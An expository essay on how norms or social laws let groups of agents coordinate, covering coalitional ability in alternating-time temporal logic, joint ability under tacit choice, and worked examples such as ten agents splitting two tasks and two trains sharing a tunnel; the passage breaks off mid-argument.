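# How norms let a group of agents reach an outcome that no agent can reach alone

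## Outcomes that need several agents at once

Some outcomes depend on what several agents do together, so no single agent can bring them about. A boat with two oarsmen goes straight only if both pull in time, and traffic flows only if drivers keep to the same side of the road. Even a group that can bring about such an outcome may fail, because its members choose separately and their choices do not fit together. One remedy is a norm, which in the theory of multi-agent systems is a rule that specifies which actions each agent may take in each situation. This theory is the branch of computer science that deals with robots, programs or people acting in a shared environment. Philosophers and game theorists studied the same problem earlier under the name of convention, though they asked somewhat different questions about it.

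An agent is anything that chooses between actions. A state is a complete description of the situation in which the agents choose their next actions. All the agents' choices together form a joint action, which determines the next state. Each agent picks only its own part of the joint action, often without seeing what the others pick. A coalition is any set of agents, and the grand coalition is the set of all agents.

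### Coordination problems

*Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), gives the classic example of two men who row a boat together "tho' they have never given promises to each other". If one pulls faster than the other, the boat turns, so each does better to match his partner's stroke. Many rhythms would work equally well, provided both men keep the same one. Hume explained that each man acts on the assumption that the other will do his part. He thought that rules of property develop in the same way, slowly, as people learn from experience the disadvantages of breaking them.

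Two drivers approach each other, and each can keep left or keep right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise they crash and each gets 0. Both-left and both-right are Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent gains by changing only her own action. Nothing in the situation favours either equilibrium, so even a driver who reasons without error and wants only to arrive safely does not know what to do until she knows what the other driver will do. Self-driving cars face this difficulty too. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists the side of the road among the local conventions that a self-driving car would benefit from understanding.

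A coordination problem is a situation in which agents do well only if their choices match, and in which more than one matching combination exists. Matching choices can be different actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the case of two people whose telephone call drops. If both call back, both hear a busy signal; if both wait, nobody calls. One must call while the other waits, and either person can be the caller. Each would prefer the other to pay for the call, so their interests conflict a little, but both prefer either arrangement to not talking.

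The prisoner's dilemma differs from the drivers' problem. Two prisoners under separate interrogation each stay silent or confess. Suppose that each gets 2 if both stay silent and 1 if both confess, while a prisoner who confesses alone gets 3 and leaves the silent one with 0. Confessing is then better whatever the other does, since it gives 3 rather than 2 if the other stays silent and 1 rather than 0 if the other confesses. A driver who knew which side the other car would take would have no problem left, but a prisoner who knew what the other would do would still confess. Talking would also be enough for the drivers, but it is not obvious that it would help the prisoners. Hawke (2017) remarks in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* that the prisoners would plausibly need binding commitments to a common goal, and that the chance to communicate would not be enough by itself.

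### Ten agents and two tasks

Coordination can be harder with many agents than with two. *Big, but not unruly* (Pedersen, Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak, 2014) describes a system with two tasks and any number of agents (a multiple of ten, for simplicity). Every agent must contribute to exactly one task. A task fails if too few or too many agents choose it. Task 1 succeeds if 80 to 90 per cent choose it, and task 2 succeeds if 20 to 60 per cent do.

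Task 1 needs at least 80 per cent of the agents and task 2 needs at least 20 per cent, so both tasks can succeed only if the split is exactly 80 to 20. With ten agents, we can list every case. Each agent has two options, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint actions, or assignments of agents to tasks.

| Agents on task 1 | Agents on task 2 | Task 1 | Task 2 | Assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | fails | fails | 1 |
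| 9 | 1 | succeeds | fails | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | succeeds | succeeds | 45 |
| 4 to 7 | 3 to 6 | fails | succeeds | 792 |
| 0 to 3 | 7 to 10 | fails | fails | 176 |

The table needs only head counts because the next state depends on how many agents choose each task, not on which agents choose it. Game theorists call this property anonymity. It makes large systems easier to analyse because there are eleven head counts to consider instead of 1,024 joint actions, and this reduction is the technical point of the work by Pedersen and colleagues. Anonymity does not help the agents choose their tasks, however. Eight of them belong on task 1 and two on task 2, but nothing about the tasks determines which two agents should take task 2.

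### What a coalition can secure, and what it can respond to

Talk of what a group "can" do is ambiguous, and the two-task example brings out at least two meanings.

A coalition can secure an outcome if its members have one choice of actions that brings the outcome about whatever the other agents do. A coalition can respond to reach an outcome if, for each choice the other agents might make, its members have some choice of actions that brings the outcome about. That choice may depend on what the others do, so the coalition has to see their choices before it acts. The two definitions differ only in the order of their quantifiers, and being able to secure an outcome is the stronger condition.

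Logicians write the first notion in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a formal language that Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced for statements about what coalitions can bring about over time. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩○φ is true in a state if the members of coalition C can act there so that φ holds in the next state, whatever the other agents do. The circle means "in the next state". *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly 1999) uses an older term for the same power from social choice theory, which calls a coalition "alpha-effective" for a set of states if it can guarantee an outcome in that set.

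ATL also has a dual operator, ⟦C⟧, which covers the second notion. The formula ⟦C⟧○φ means that C cannot avoid φ in the next state. A coalition A can respond to reach φ exactly when the agents outside A cannot guarantee that φ fails, so "A can respond to reach φ" becomes ⟦everyone outside A⟧○φ.

The grand coalition of all ten agents can secure both tasks by putting any two agents on task 2 and the other eight on task 1. No smaller coalition can. Suppose a coalition leaves out an agent, and the choices of all the other agents are fixed in any way. If the agent left out moves from task 1 to task 2, the number of agents on task 2 goes up by one. That number cannot be two both before and after the move, so at least one of the agent's options prevents the outcome. The argument holds for a group of any size because exactly one number of agents on task 2 works.

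A group can reach the outcome more easily if it can respond to what the other agents do. Suppose exactly two of ten agents must take task 2, and nine of the ten can see what the tenth does. If the tenth takes task 2, one of the nine does too; if the tenth takes task 1, two of the nine take task 2. A group of eight can also manage this, because the other two agents can put at most two on task 2, and the eight can supply any that are missing. A group of seven cannot, because the other three may all choose task 2. Pedersen and colleagues give the example of a coalition of 60 per cent, which cannot achieve task 1 if the remaining 40 per cent all choose task 2, even if it can see their choices.

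The same kind of counting gives the smallest coalition that has each power over each outcome, for ten agents:

| Outcome | Smallest coalition that can secure it | Smallest coalition that can respond to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 succeeds | 9 | 8 |
| Task 2 succeeds | 6 | 4 |
| Both succeed | 10 | 8 |

Six agents can secure task 2, for instance, by putting two of their members on it and four on task 1. The four outsiders can then raise the total on task 2 to six at most, which is still within the limit. Nine agents can secure task 1 by putting eight on it and one on task 2. The same nine can also secure task 2, but only by acting differently, since they would need at least two of their members on it. So a coalition may be able to secure either of two outcomes but not both together.

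### Being able to succeed and knowing what to do

All ten agents together can secure both tasks, and all ten want them done, but it does not follow that they will do them. A group can secure an outcome if it can bring it about whatever the others do. For the grand coalition of all ten agents, the condition "whatever the others do" is empty because there are no others, so "can secure" means only that some successful assignment exists. This does not determine which assignment the agents will carry out, or how any of them would know her part in it.

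There are 45 successful assignments, one for each pair of agents that might take task 2. Any given agent is on task 1 in 36 of them and on task 2 in the other nine, so she cannot rule out either task when she tries to work out her part. She might choose task 1 because it is right in four out of five assignments. If all ten agents reason this way, they all choose task 1, and both tasks fail because task 2 has no contributors and task 1 has too many.

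Suppose instead that the agents randomise, each choosing task 2 with probability 0.2, independently of the rest. On average two agents out of ten will choose task 2, which is the right number. The probability that exactly two do so is

45 × 0.2² × 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.30.

If exactly two of ten agents must choose task 2, and each independently chooses it with probability 0.2, they succeed about 30 per cent of the time. No other shared probability does better, and with a fair coin they succeed only about 4 per cent of the time (45 chances in 1,024). Larger groups succeed less often. With 100 agents, exactly 20 must choose task 2. About 5 × 10²⁰ assignments meet this requirement, but agents with no way to settle on one of them succeed only about 10 per cent of the time. The number choosing task 2 averages 20 but typically differs from it by about four, and missing by even one is a failure. For large groups,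 the chance of success is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of agents, so a group four times as large has about half the chance.

A group may have the power to reach an outcome while its members lack a way to select the same means. This can be called the selection gap. Standard logics of coalitional power overlook it. Hawke notes that they tacitly assume a coalition's members can communicate reliably and agree on a plan. He borrows two terms from the game theorist John Harsanyi. In a vocal game, players can talk at will, while in a tacit game, the members of a coalition have no reliable communication. ATL, one of the standard logics, describes what coalitions can do in vocal games. In a tacit game, a coalition that is "able" to win in the ATL sense may still have to rely on luck. Hawke gives the example of two generals, camped on separate hills above an enemy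 fortress, who will win if they attack at the same time. Because they have no messenger and no prior agreement about the hour, they may win by luck but cannot ensure a victory.

Three small games show why some tacit games have a selection gap and others don't. In each, two agents who share a goal and know the rules choose 0 or 1. In the first game, they fail only if both choose 1, so either agent can guarantee success by choosing 0, and they need no coordination. In the second, they succeed only if both choose 0. Neither can guarantee success alone, but each knows that choosing 1 guarantees failure and can count on the other to know it too, so both choose 0. The third game is the same as the second, except that they also succeed if both choose 1. The goal is now easier in the sense that more joint actions reach it, but the agents can no longer rely on success, because neither has a reason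 to avoid 1 and each must guess what the other will choose.

### Joint ability

A definition of group ability has to account for what the agents know and how they reason, because a working combination of strategies may exist without the agents being able to settle on it. In *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability*, Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance (2007) count a group as able to reach a goal only if every combination of strategies its members might reasonably end up with would work. The standard logics require only that a working combination exists. Ghaderi et al. object that this is enough only if the members can communicate freely and agree on that combination.

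The construction runs in rounds. A strategy is a plan that gives an agent an action for each situation in which it is her turn to act, and she must know what that action is when her turn comes. Every agent begins with all her strategies. In each round, she drops a strategy if she still has a better one, meaning one that she believes succeeds whenever the dropped strategy would, while she does not believe the converse. In making this comparison, she considers only the strategies that the other agents have kept so far, so she may be able to drop more of her own as they drop theirs. The strategies that survive every round are her preferred strategies. The team has joint ability to reach the goal if all combinations of the agents' preferred strategies reach it. This procedure is related to the iterated elimination of weakly dominated strategies in game theory.

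Ghaderi and colleagues give examples with two agents, P and Q, who act in turn and see each other's actions. P goes first. Each either does a certain action A or does something else. P knows whether some fact holds. Q doesn't, but she knows that P knows. Suppose first that the goal is for only P to do A if the fact holds, and for only Q to do A if it doesn't. Together they can reach this goal. Only one choice makes sense for P in each case, so Q can infer from his action whether the fact holds, and she then does the opposite of what he did.

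Now suppose that P's action no longer matters: Q must refrain from A if the fact holds and do A if it does not, and P may do either. Every course of action that achieved the old goal also achieves the new one. But P could now signal that the fact holds either by doing A or by not doing it, and Q cannot tell which signal he is using. Making the goal easier has therefore removed the team's joint ability. Joint ability returns if the goal is relaxed again, so that the team also succeeds when the fact does not hold and both agents refrain. P can then guarantee success when the fact is false by refraining, whatever Q does. So if Q sees him do A, she can infer that the fact holds and that she should refrain. If she sees him refrain, she can refrain too, because that succeeds whether or not the fact holds.

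By the same test, the ten agents lack joint ability, although in ATL they have the power to secure both tasks. Each agent has two strategies, task 1 and task 2. If she chooses task 1, both tasks are completed only when exactly two of the other nine choose task 2. If she chooses task 2, exactly one of the others must choose it too. Neither strategy is at least as good as the other in all cases, so she drops neither, and further rounds change nothing. All 1,024 joint actions remain, and 979 of them fail to complete both tasks.

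Ghaderi and colleagues build their account for agents who act in turn, and they say that simultaneous actions are harder to handle, so applying it to the ten agents extends it beyond its original setting. Turn-taking would make a large difference here, because the gap arises when the agents choose without seeing one another's choices. If the ten chose one after another in public, the later agents could see how many had already gone to task 2 and join them if more were needed.

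The test is also strict. A team lacks joint ability if its agents' knowledge and reasoning do not guarantee success, but it may still succeed, and not only by luck. Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people often solve coordination problems by settling on whatever option stands out. Hawke deliberately sets such devices aside to see what agents can guarantee without them.

Ghaderi and colleagues also prove that joint ability holds in a very simple case, where every agent correctly believes that a certain combination of strategies works and believes that no other combination does. The team is then jointly able to reach the goal, because each agent will prefer her own part in that combination. The ten agents, by contrast, have 45 combinations that work, so something that ruled out 44 of them would help.

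### Norms as rules, and as expectations

A rule can coordinate the agents by leaving each one a single permitted action. For example, if the rule is "Agents 3 and 7 take task 2, and all the others take task 1" and every agent follows it, both tasks succeed. The rule works by removing options, without giving any agent a new ability. Some of the removed options were just as good, since agents 4 and 9 would have done equally well on task 2.

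Shoham and Tennenholtz (1992), in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies*, were among the first to treat such rules as something to design for artificial agents. They called the rules social laws and developed the idea at length in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995), where they credit earlier work by Moses and Tennenholtz with making it explicit. Their main example is a building full of mobile robots. A Stanford project at the time planned for about a hundred, each programmed by a different member of the department. Robots in a shared space get in each other's way when their paths cross or when one takes an object that another needs.

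A designer might deal with this by having a single programmer write every robot's behaviour. But no one person controls all the robots in such a building, and the programmer would have to revise her work whenever a robot came or went. At the other extreme, each programmer could do as she pleased and leave the robots to resolve conflicts as they arose, by negotiating or appealing to a central controller. The robots might then have to negotiate at every step, or the controller might receive more requests than it could handle. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a middle way, in which every robot keeps to the right of the path. Each programmer gives up plans that involve travelling on the left, and in return she can assume that no other robot will meet hers head-on, without any need for an arbiter or negotiation.

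They also regarded the two extremes as social laws, with the single programmer's law dictating everything and the unconstrained programmers' law being empty. A good law lies somewhere in between, strict enough to prevent the conflicts and loose enough to let each agent pursue its own ends. In this literature, "social law", "normative system" and "norm" all mean roughly the same thing, a restriction on which actions agents may take in which states. A designer outside the system draws it up in advance. Pedersen and colleagues explicitly leave out obligations and institutions.

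Philosophers generally use related words, such as "convention", to mean something else. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in what people actually do. Everyone in a population conforms to it in a recurring situation and expects the others to conform. They have about the same preferences, and each prefers that everyone conform, provided that nearly everyone does. A convention is also arbitrary, in that there must be another regularity they would have preferred to keep on the same terms if it had been the established one. All this must be common knowledge. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes this account as still arguably the received view in philosophy, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that hardly any part of it has escaped criticism. Margaret Gilbert, for example, objected that a social circle may have a convention of sending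 thank-you notes after dinner parties even if few people still send them.

In *The Rules We Live By*, Cristina Bicchieri (2006) defines social norms more by what people believe than by how they behave. She holds that a norm exists only if enough people believe that it exists and applies to a given kind of situation, and expect enough others to follow it there. Their preference for following it depends on those expectations. She distinguishes empirical expectations, which concern what other people will do, from normative ones, which concern what other people think one ought to do. A norm in her sense can survive with very little visible compliance. Her example is an account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and so create a debt. They avoided situations where the norm of reciprocity would apply, which would make no sense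 if the norm had not existed.

She also distinguishes social norms from conventions by the problems they address. Conventions solve coordination problems, in which everyone benefits from following the rule as long as others follow it. Social norms apply to mixed-motive situations, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where agents could all gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. In her view, a social norm turns such a situation into a coordination problem, because people who expect others to cooperate, and prefer to cooperate if others do, now do best by doing the same. If that expectation fails, they go back to playing the original game.

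Shoham and Tennenholtz's definition of a norm includes neither kind of condition. The rule about agents 3 and 7 is a norm under this definition as soon as someone writes it down, even if no agent has heard of it. It would become a convention by Lewis's definition only once the agents regularly acted on it and expected each other to, and a social norm by Bicchieri's only if they had the necessary beliefs and conditional preferences. Because the computer scientists' definition omits these conditions, one can first work out, by counting and logic, whether a rule would produce the outcome if everyone complied, and then ask separately what the agents must know and why they would comply. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both prisoners do well if both obey the norm "Stay silent", but each still gains by confessing.

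## A norm as a table of allowed actions

The rule that puts agents 3 and 7 on task 2 fits into one sentence because the ten agents choose only once. Agents that act repeatedly in a changing situation need a longer rule. We can picture it as a table with a row for each state and a column for each agent, where each cell lists the actions that the agent may take in that state. *Social Laws in Alternating Time* (van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge) formalizes this picture. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) still compares its own logic with the 2007 version of that formalization.

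### The definition

The definition starts from a system without any norm. The system has a finite set of states, including an initial state q₀, and a finite set of agents, each with her own actions. The system's description lists the states in which each action is physically possible, and it gives the next state for each state and each joint action possible there.

A norm, which van der Hoek and colleagues call a behavioural constraint, is a function β that assigns to each action α the set β(α) of states in which the norm forbids α. The table's cell for an agent in state q contains her physically possible actions in q, except every action α for which q belongs to β(α). Each action belongs to only one agent, so "the eastbound train moves" and "the westbound train moves" are different actions, and a norm can forbid one while allowing the other.

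Each cell must contain at least one allowed action, even if that action is to do nothing, because otherwise the agent would break the norm whatever she did. Galimullin and colleagues ensure the same condition differently. In their logic, a designer may try to remove any actions, but an agent who would be left with none in some state keeps all the actions she had there.

Implementing a norm deletes from the system every transition that the norm forbids, and leaves the states and other transitions unchanged. A transition is deleted if the norm forbids even one agent's part in the joint action. S†β denotes the system that results from implementing norm β in system S. The definition assumes full compliance, since agents in S†β cannot take the forbidden actions. A later chapter, *Social Laws and Anti-Social Behaviour* (van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, 2008), keeps the forbidden actions in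 the model to study agents who take them.

The objective φ is a formula of ATL, the logic of what coalitions can secure. A norm β is effective for φ if

S†β, q₀ ⊨ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□φ.

The square means "always", and ∅ is the coalition with no members. Every agent is outside this coalition, so the formula means that φ holds in every state the agents can reach from q₀ once the forbidden transitions are removed.

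Implementing a norm only deletes actions, so every course of events that is possible under the norm was already possible without it, and a norm cannot make up for an action that the group lacks. Galimullin and colleagues describe two robots that carry a heavy oxygen tank around a circular route. The route connects a salon, a balcony that is too warm for the tank, and the room of Bob, who needs the tank. The tank moves only if both robots go the same way. The first robot can go left or right, but the second can only go left. Going left from the salon takes them to the balcony and then to Bob. A norm that forbids the first robot to go left before the tank reaches Bob would keep the tank off the balcony, but it would also leave the tank stuck in the salon. If the designer first enables the second robot to go right, the same norm works, because the robots can then take the tank straight to Bob.

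### Two trains and a tunnel

In van der Hoek and colleagues' running example, an eastbound and a westbound train each run on their own circular track, and both tracks pass through one narrow tunnel. At each step, each train either moves or idles. Moving takes a train from "away" to "waiting", from "waiting" into the tunnel, or from the tunnel back to "away". Both trains start "away". If both are in the tunnel at once, they crash and never move again.

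Each train has three possible positions, so the system has nine states.

| State | Eastbound train | Westbound train | Joint action that causes a crash | Restriction under the priority norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | away | away | none | none |
| q₁ | away | waiting | none | none |
| q₂ | away | in tunnel | none | none |
| q₃ | waiting | away | none | none |
| q₄ | in tunnel | away | none | none |
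| q₅ | waiting | waiting | both move | eastbound must idle |
| q₆ | waiting | in tunnel | eastbound moves, westbound idles | eastbound must idle |
| q₇ | in tunnel | waiting | westbound moves, eastbound idles | westbound must idle |
| q₈ | in tunnel | in tunnel | already crashed | none |

The first objective is simply that the trains do not crash:

O₁ = ¬(in_E ∧ in_W).

The trains can enter the crash state q₈ from only three states, q₅, q₆ and q₇, and in each of these only one of the four joint actions leads to q₈. The norm in the last column, which we call the priority norm, forbids the eastbound train to move in q₅ and q₆ and the westbound train to move in q₇. Each of the three dangerous joint actions includes a forbidden move, so trains that follow the norm cannot reach q₈, and the norm is effective for O₁.

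The priority norm deletes six transitions, although only three of them lead to a crash, because a norm restricts each agent's actions separately and cannot single out a combination of actions. In q₆, for example, the norm keeps the eastbound train from entering an occupied tunnel by forbidding it to move. This also rules out a safe exchange in which the westbound train leaves just as the eastbound one enters. In q₇ the norm rules out the same exchange with the trains' roles reversed, and in q₅ it also prevents the eastbound train from entering an empty tunnel while the other train stays put.

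The norm gives no train a new action, but it can increase a train's power, meaning what the train can secure. Suppose that both trains are waiting. Without a norm, the westbound train cannot secure a safe entry, because the eastbound train might enter at the same moment. Letting the eastbound train go first does not help, since it might also wait, or might enter and stay there. Under the priority norm, the westbound train secures a safe entry by moving.

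### Objectives that exclude useless norms

A norm that forbids both trains from ever moving is also effective for O₁, because the trains never enter the tunnel and so can't crash in it. This standstill norm meets the definition, since each train is still allowed to idle in every state. The problem is that O₁ requires only safety.

Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore strengthen it. Their second objective, O₂, keeps O₁ and adds three conditions for each train:

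- if it is away, it can secure that it will eventually be waiting;
- if it is waiting, it can secure that it will eventually be in the tunnel without a crash;
- if it is in the tunnel, it can secure that it will be away at the next step.

Here, a train "can secure" an outcome only if it can do so whatever the other train does under the norm. The standstill norm fails because a train that is away can never reach the tunnel entrance. The priority norm also fails, because it allows the westbound train to stay in the tunnel forever, and the eastbound train would then never get to enter. Atkinson and Bench-Capon notice this problem in *Co-ordination and Co-operation in Agent Systems* and assume that a train will leave the tunnel as soon as it can, so that no law is needed to make it leave.

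A designer who does not want to rely on that assumption can add a ban on lingering in the tunnel. In the slides for their paper, van der Hoek and colleagues list the priority norm with this ban as effective for O₂, but their wording still allows both trains to idle forever when both are waiting. The eastbound train must idle then, and the westbound train may idle too because it is outside the tunnel, so the eastbound train may never get in. The designer can prevent this by adding a table entry that requires the westbound train to move when both are waiting. The westbound train then enters the tunnel and must leave at the next step, so the eastbound train can enter on the third step whatever the westbound train does. With this change, every condition of O₂ holds in every state that the trains can reach.

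Shoham and Tennenholtz had ruled out useless norms by definition. According to van der Hoek and colleagues, they gave each agent a set of focal states and counted a social law as useful only if every agent could still get from any of its focal states to any other. An objective in ATL is more flexible because the designer can specify which powers each agent should keep and in which states, but she has to think of them. The standstill norm and the idle westbound train both satisfy an objective as written, or nearly do, while defeating its purpose.

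### Why the norm must name a train

The priority norm favours the westbound train, but Atkinson and Bench-Capon observe that changing only the first of its three restrictions would favour the eastbound train instead. Nothing about the tunnel gives a reason to prefer either version, but this does not mean that a designer could avoid the choice by treating the trains alike.

Suppose a norm allows both trains the same actions whenever their positions are the same. In q₀, both are away, and if both must idle, they never leave. So the norm must allow both to move, and they may then arrive at the entrance together, in q₅. If both must idle there, they are stuck, and if both may move, they may crash. So no norm of this kind can satisfy O₂. To prevent the trains from arriving together, the designer would have to choose which one sets off first, which is the same choice one step earlier.

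The nine states do not record which train arrived first, so the trains cannot follow a rule such as "whoever arrives first goes first", which seems to avoid naming either train. Even if the states did record it, the rule would not cover trains that arrive together. Careful reasoning by each train does not settle which one goes either. Atkinson and Bench-Capon work through the reasoning of a selfish but careful eastbound train in q₅. It expects the other train to move, sees that moving as well would cause a crash, and stays still. If the westbound train reasons in the same way, both wait while the tunnel is empty.

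The asymmetry also appears if the objective refers to which actions are legal. Van der Hoek and colleagues add statements of the form "the eastbound train may move" to the language. No norm can prevent a crash while always allowing both trains to move, because they go from q₀ to q₈ if each train moves twice. A norm can prevent a crash while always allowing one particular train to move, and this works for either train.

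In other problems, the designer can give every agent the same rule. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) describes two agents on a small grid who can each move north, south, east or west. If they end up in the same place, they are stuck there with a reward of 0. Without a law, neither agent can guarantee itself more than 0, since the other could always run into it. A law that lets agents move only clockwise ensures that both reach their destinations and receive a reward of 1, because agents moving in the same direction stay out of each other's way. A shared rule would not work for the two trains at the tunnel mouth, because they would either both stop or both enter.

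### One allowed action in every state

The most restrictive norms leave exactly one action in every cell. Such a norm amounts to a dictatorship, because if everyone complies, the initial state determines everything that happens afterwards. The rule about agents 3 and 7 is one example, and another, for the trains, is "both trains always move, except that the eastbound train idles when both are waiting".

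Under this rule the trains go from q₀ to q₅ and then repeat the cycle q₆, q₄, q₁ forever. Each passes through the tunnel once every three steps, and neither has to wait again after the eastbound train's single pause. The priority norm makes a waiting train hold back until the tunnel is empty, so two trains that take turns need at least four steps for a full round. The dictatorship can permit the exchange in q₆ because it also requires the train in the tunnel to leave.

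This speed has drawbacks. If the westbound train stalls in the tunnel for a single step, the eastbound train enters on schedule and they crash. Under the priority norm, the eastbound train would only be late. Neither train can stop for repairs or stay away when it has no reason to travel. The designer had to decide every movement in advance, which Shoham and Tennenholtz wanted to avoid.

The dictatorship satisfies O₂, so O₂ does not protect the trains' freedom, even though it is stated in terms of what each train can secure. When every agent has one allowed action in every state, every coalition has only one course of action, so it can secure exactly what will happen. A train that has to enter the tunnel two steps from now can therefore secure that it will, though it has no choice. To protect a real choice, the objective must require that an agent can secure either of two incompatible outcomes.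 For example, it could require that a train that is away can secure that it will be waiting at the next step, and can also secure that it will still be away. The priority norm meets this requirement because a train that is away may either move or idle, while no dictatorship can meet it because the train would have only one allowed action.

### Telling the states apart

To follow a table of allowed actions, an agent has to know which row applies. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that both of their trains have perfect information about the situation. The definition of an effective norm deletes the forbidden transitions without specifying what agents know or how they would recognise those transitions.

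Logicians describe an agent's ignorance by linking the states that the agent cannot tell apart. In *Social Laws and Anti-Social Behaviour*, van der Hoek and colleagues apply this to the trains by assuming that each train knows its own position and nothing about the other's. A waiting eastbound train therefore cannot distinguish between q₃, q₅ and q₆. The priority norm allows it to move in q₃, where the other train is away, but forbids it to move in q₅ and q₆.

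The train cannot carry out such an instruction, because an agent "has no way of choosing different actions in indistinguishable situations" (*Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource*, 2018). *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) states this as a condition on strategies. If an agent cannot distinguish state q from state q′, her strategy s must give the same action in both, so s(q) = s(q′).

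The eastbound train therefore has to do the same thing in all three states. If it moves, it breaks the norm whenever the true state is q₅ or q₆, and it may crash. If it idles, it always complies but never enters the tunnel. Similarly, while the westbound train waits, it cannot tell q₁ and q₅, where it may move, from q₇, where it may not. If both trains idle to be sure of complying, they avoid a crash but neither ever goes through the tunnel, and the priority norm is then hardly more useful than the standstill norm.

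With full information, a norm can achieve O₂, but no table of allowed actions can if each train sees only its own position. For both trains to have any chance of getting through, each must be allowed to move when it is away and when it is waiting. Both can then move at the first step and again at the second, which takes them from q₀ through q₅ to q₈. So every norm that these trains could follow either permits a crash or keeps at least one of them out of the tunnel for good.

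Duties cause more trouble than prohibitions when an agent is unsure of the state. She can still be certain of complying if some action is allowed in every state she considers possible, as idling is for both waiting trains under the priority norm. The amended norm, which achieves O₂, requires the westbound train to move in q₅ and to idle in q₇. The train cannot tell these two states apart, so whatever it does while it waits may break the norm, even though every cell in the table contains an allowed action.

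The natural remedy is to require that a norm allow an agent the same actions in any two states she cannot distinguish. Ågotnes discusses the corresponding condition for physically available actions in *Action and Knowledge in Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, where it ensures that an agent knows what she can do. The two conditions that *Social Laws and Anti-Social Behaviour* places on its models do not include this requirement for allowed actions. The chapter gives the trains the priority norm even though their blindness prevents them from using it. This fits its purpose of showing a designer what holds in the system when various agents comply, but a designer who wants the trains to use the norm themselves needs the extra requirement.

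*Knowledge and social laws* (van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, 2005) presents a framework that can express rules about how an agent should behave if she knows a certain thing. The objective can also concern knowledge, for instance that one agent can ensure that another knows something. In the tunnel example, such a rule might be "the eastbound train may enter only if it knows that the westbound train is away". The train can follow this rule because it can tell whether it knows this. But if it sees only its own position, it never knows that the other train is away, so it never enters.

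The trains lack information, but they need very little of it. A signal showing the eastbound train whether the other train is away lets it distinguish q₃ from q₅ and q₆. A second signal, showing the westbound train whether the tunnel is occupied, lets it distinguish q₇ from q₁ and q₅. With one yes-or-no signal each, the trains can follow even the amended norm, because a westbound train that sees an empty tunnel can always move. A shared clock would also work. If the eastbound train idles only at the first step and the trains otherwise always move, they never meet in the tunnel, and neither has to see the other. This timetable depends on the step number as well as the trains' positions, so the state would have to include the step number. The timetable also fails if either train runs late.

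A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by writing the norm in terms of what each agent already sees. On the grid, an agent needs only her own position to know which way is clockwise. *Social Laws and Anti-Social Behaviour* gives a more intricate example, the alternating bit protocol, in which a sender transmits a string of bits over a channel that sometimes loses messages. The sender repeats each bit until an acknowledgement arrives. Without labels, the receiver could not tell a new bit from a repetition when two successive bits are equal, so the sender labels the bits alternately 0 and 1, and the receiver acknowledges each bit with the same label.

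The state consists of four binary facts, which make sixteen possible states: the label the sender last sent, the label of the last acknowledgement that reached it, the label the receiver last received, and the label the receiver last acknowledged. The sender knows only the first two facts and the receiver only the last two, so each can distinguish only four groups of states. The norm requires the sender to use label 1 if the last acknowledgement that reached it carried 0, and label 0 if it carried 1. It requires the receiver to acknowledge whichever label it last received. In every state, each agent has exactly one allowed action, which it can work out from what it has received.

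## How much a norm must fix: a worked example

In the two-task example the agents choose only once, so a norm for them is a table with a single row. Each agent's cell lists the tasks that agent may choose: task 1, task 2 or both. The norm assigns some agents to task 1, assigns others to task 2, and leaves the rest free to choose. Since only the number of agents on each task matters, we can work out by counting how much freedom a designer can leave them.

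With ten agents, task 1 succeeds if one or two of them work on task 2, and task 2 succeeds if two to six do. Both tasks succeed only if exactly two agents work on task 2.

### When everyone complies and nobody coordinates

Suppose first that all ten agents comply and choose at the same time, with no coordination beyond the norm. If the norm requires *t* agents to do task 2 and leaves *f* agents free to choose, the number on task 2 can be anything from *t* to *t* + *f*. The designer cannot count on the free agents to choose helpfully, so every number in that range must lead to success.

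As in the tunnel, the norm restricts each agent separately, so it cannot forbid a combination of actions that it allows individually. If it allows agents 3 and 7 each to take task 2, it cannot forbid them from both taking it.

For task 1, the range may run from one to two, so one agent can be free. For task 2, it may run from two to six, so four agents can be free. For both tasks together, the range must begin and end at two, so no agent can be free.

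| Objective | Ordered onto task 2 | Free | Ordered onto task 1 | Number of such norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 succeeds | 1 | 1 | 8 | 90 |
| Task 2 succeeds | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3,150 |
| Both succeed | 2 | 0 | 8 | 45 |

The norms in the table are the least restrictive ones that work. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, call a social law minimal if it meets the designer's requirements and no law with fewer restrictions would. They prefer minimal laws because agents with more options can adapt better when their goals or surroundings change. They consider a law that sends every robot clockwise around a ring of stations too constraining, even though it is safe, because it leaves the robots nothing to decide. In the two-task example, each of the 45 norms in the last row dictates every agent's action but is still minimal, because no looser norm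 ensures that both tasks get done.

An anonymous norm allows every agent the same actions, and only three such norms are possible here. If the norm forbids nothing, anywhere from zero to ten agents may choose task 2. If it forbids either task, all ten agents end up on the other, and both tasks fail. So even when everyone complies, no anonymous norm ensures that task 2 succeeds, although five different head counts would satisfy it. A norm that ensures task 2 must specify which agents do it, even though any two would be enough.

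### "All do the same" is not a table of allowed actions

A designer may not need to give orders to everyone. Pedersen and colleagues suppose that a coalition A can coordinate its own members' actions, while the agents outside it cannot coordinate theirs. Let A have six of the ten agents. The paper suggests that both tasks can then succeed if the norm only requires the four outsiders to perform the same action, since A can adapt to whichever action they choose.

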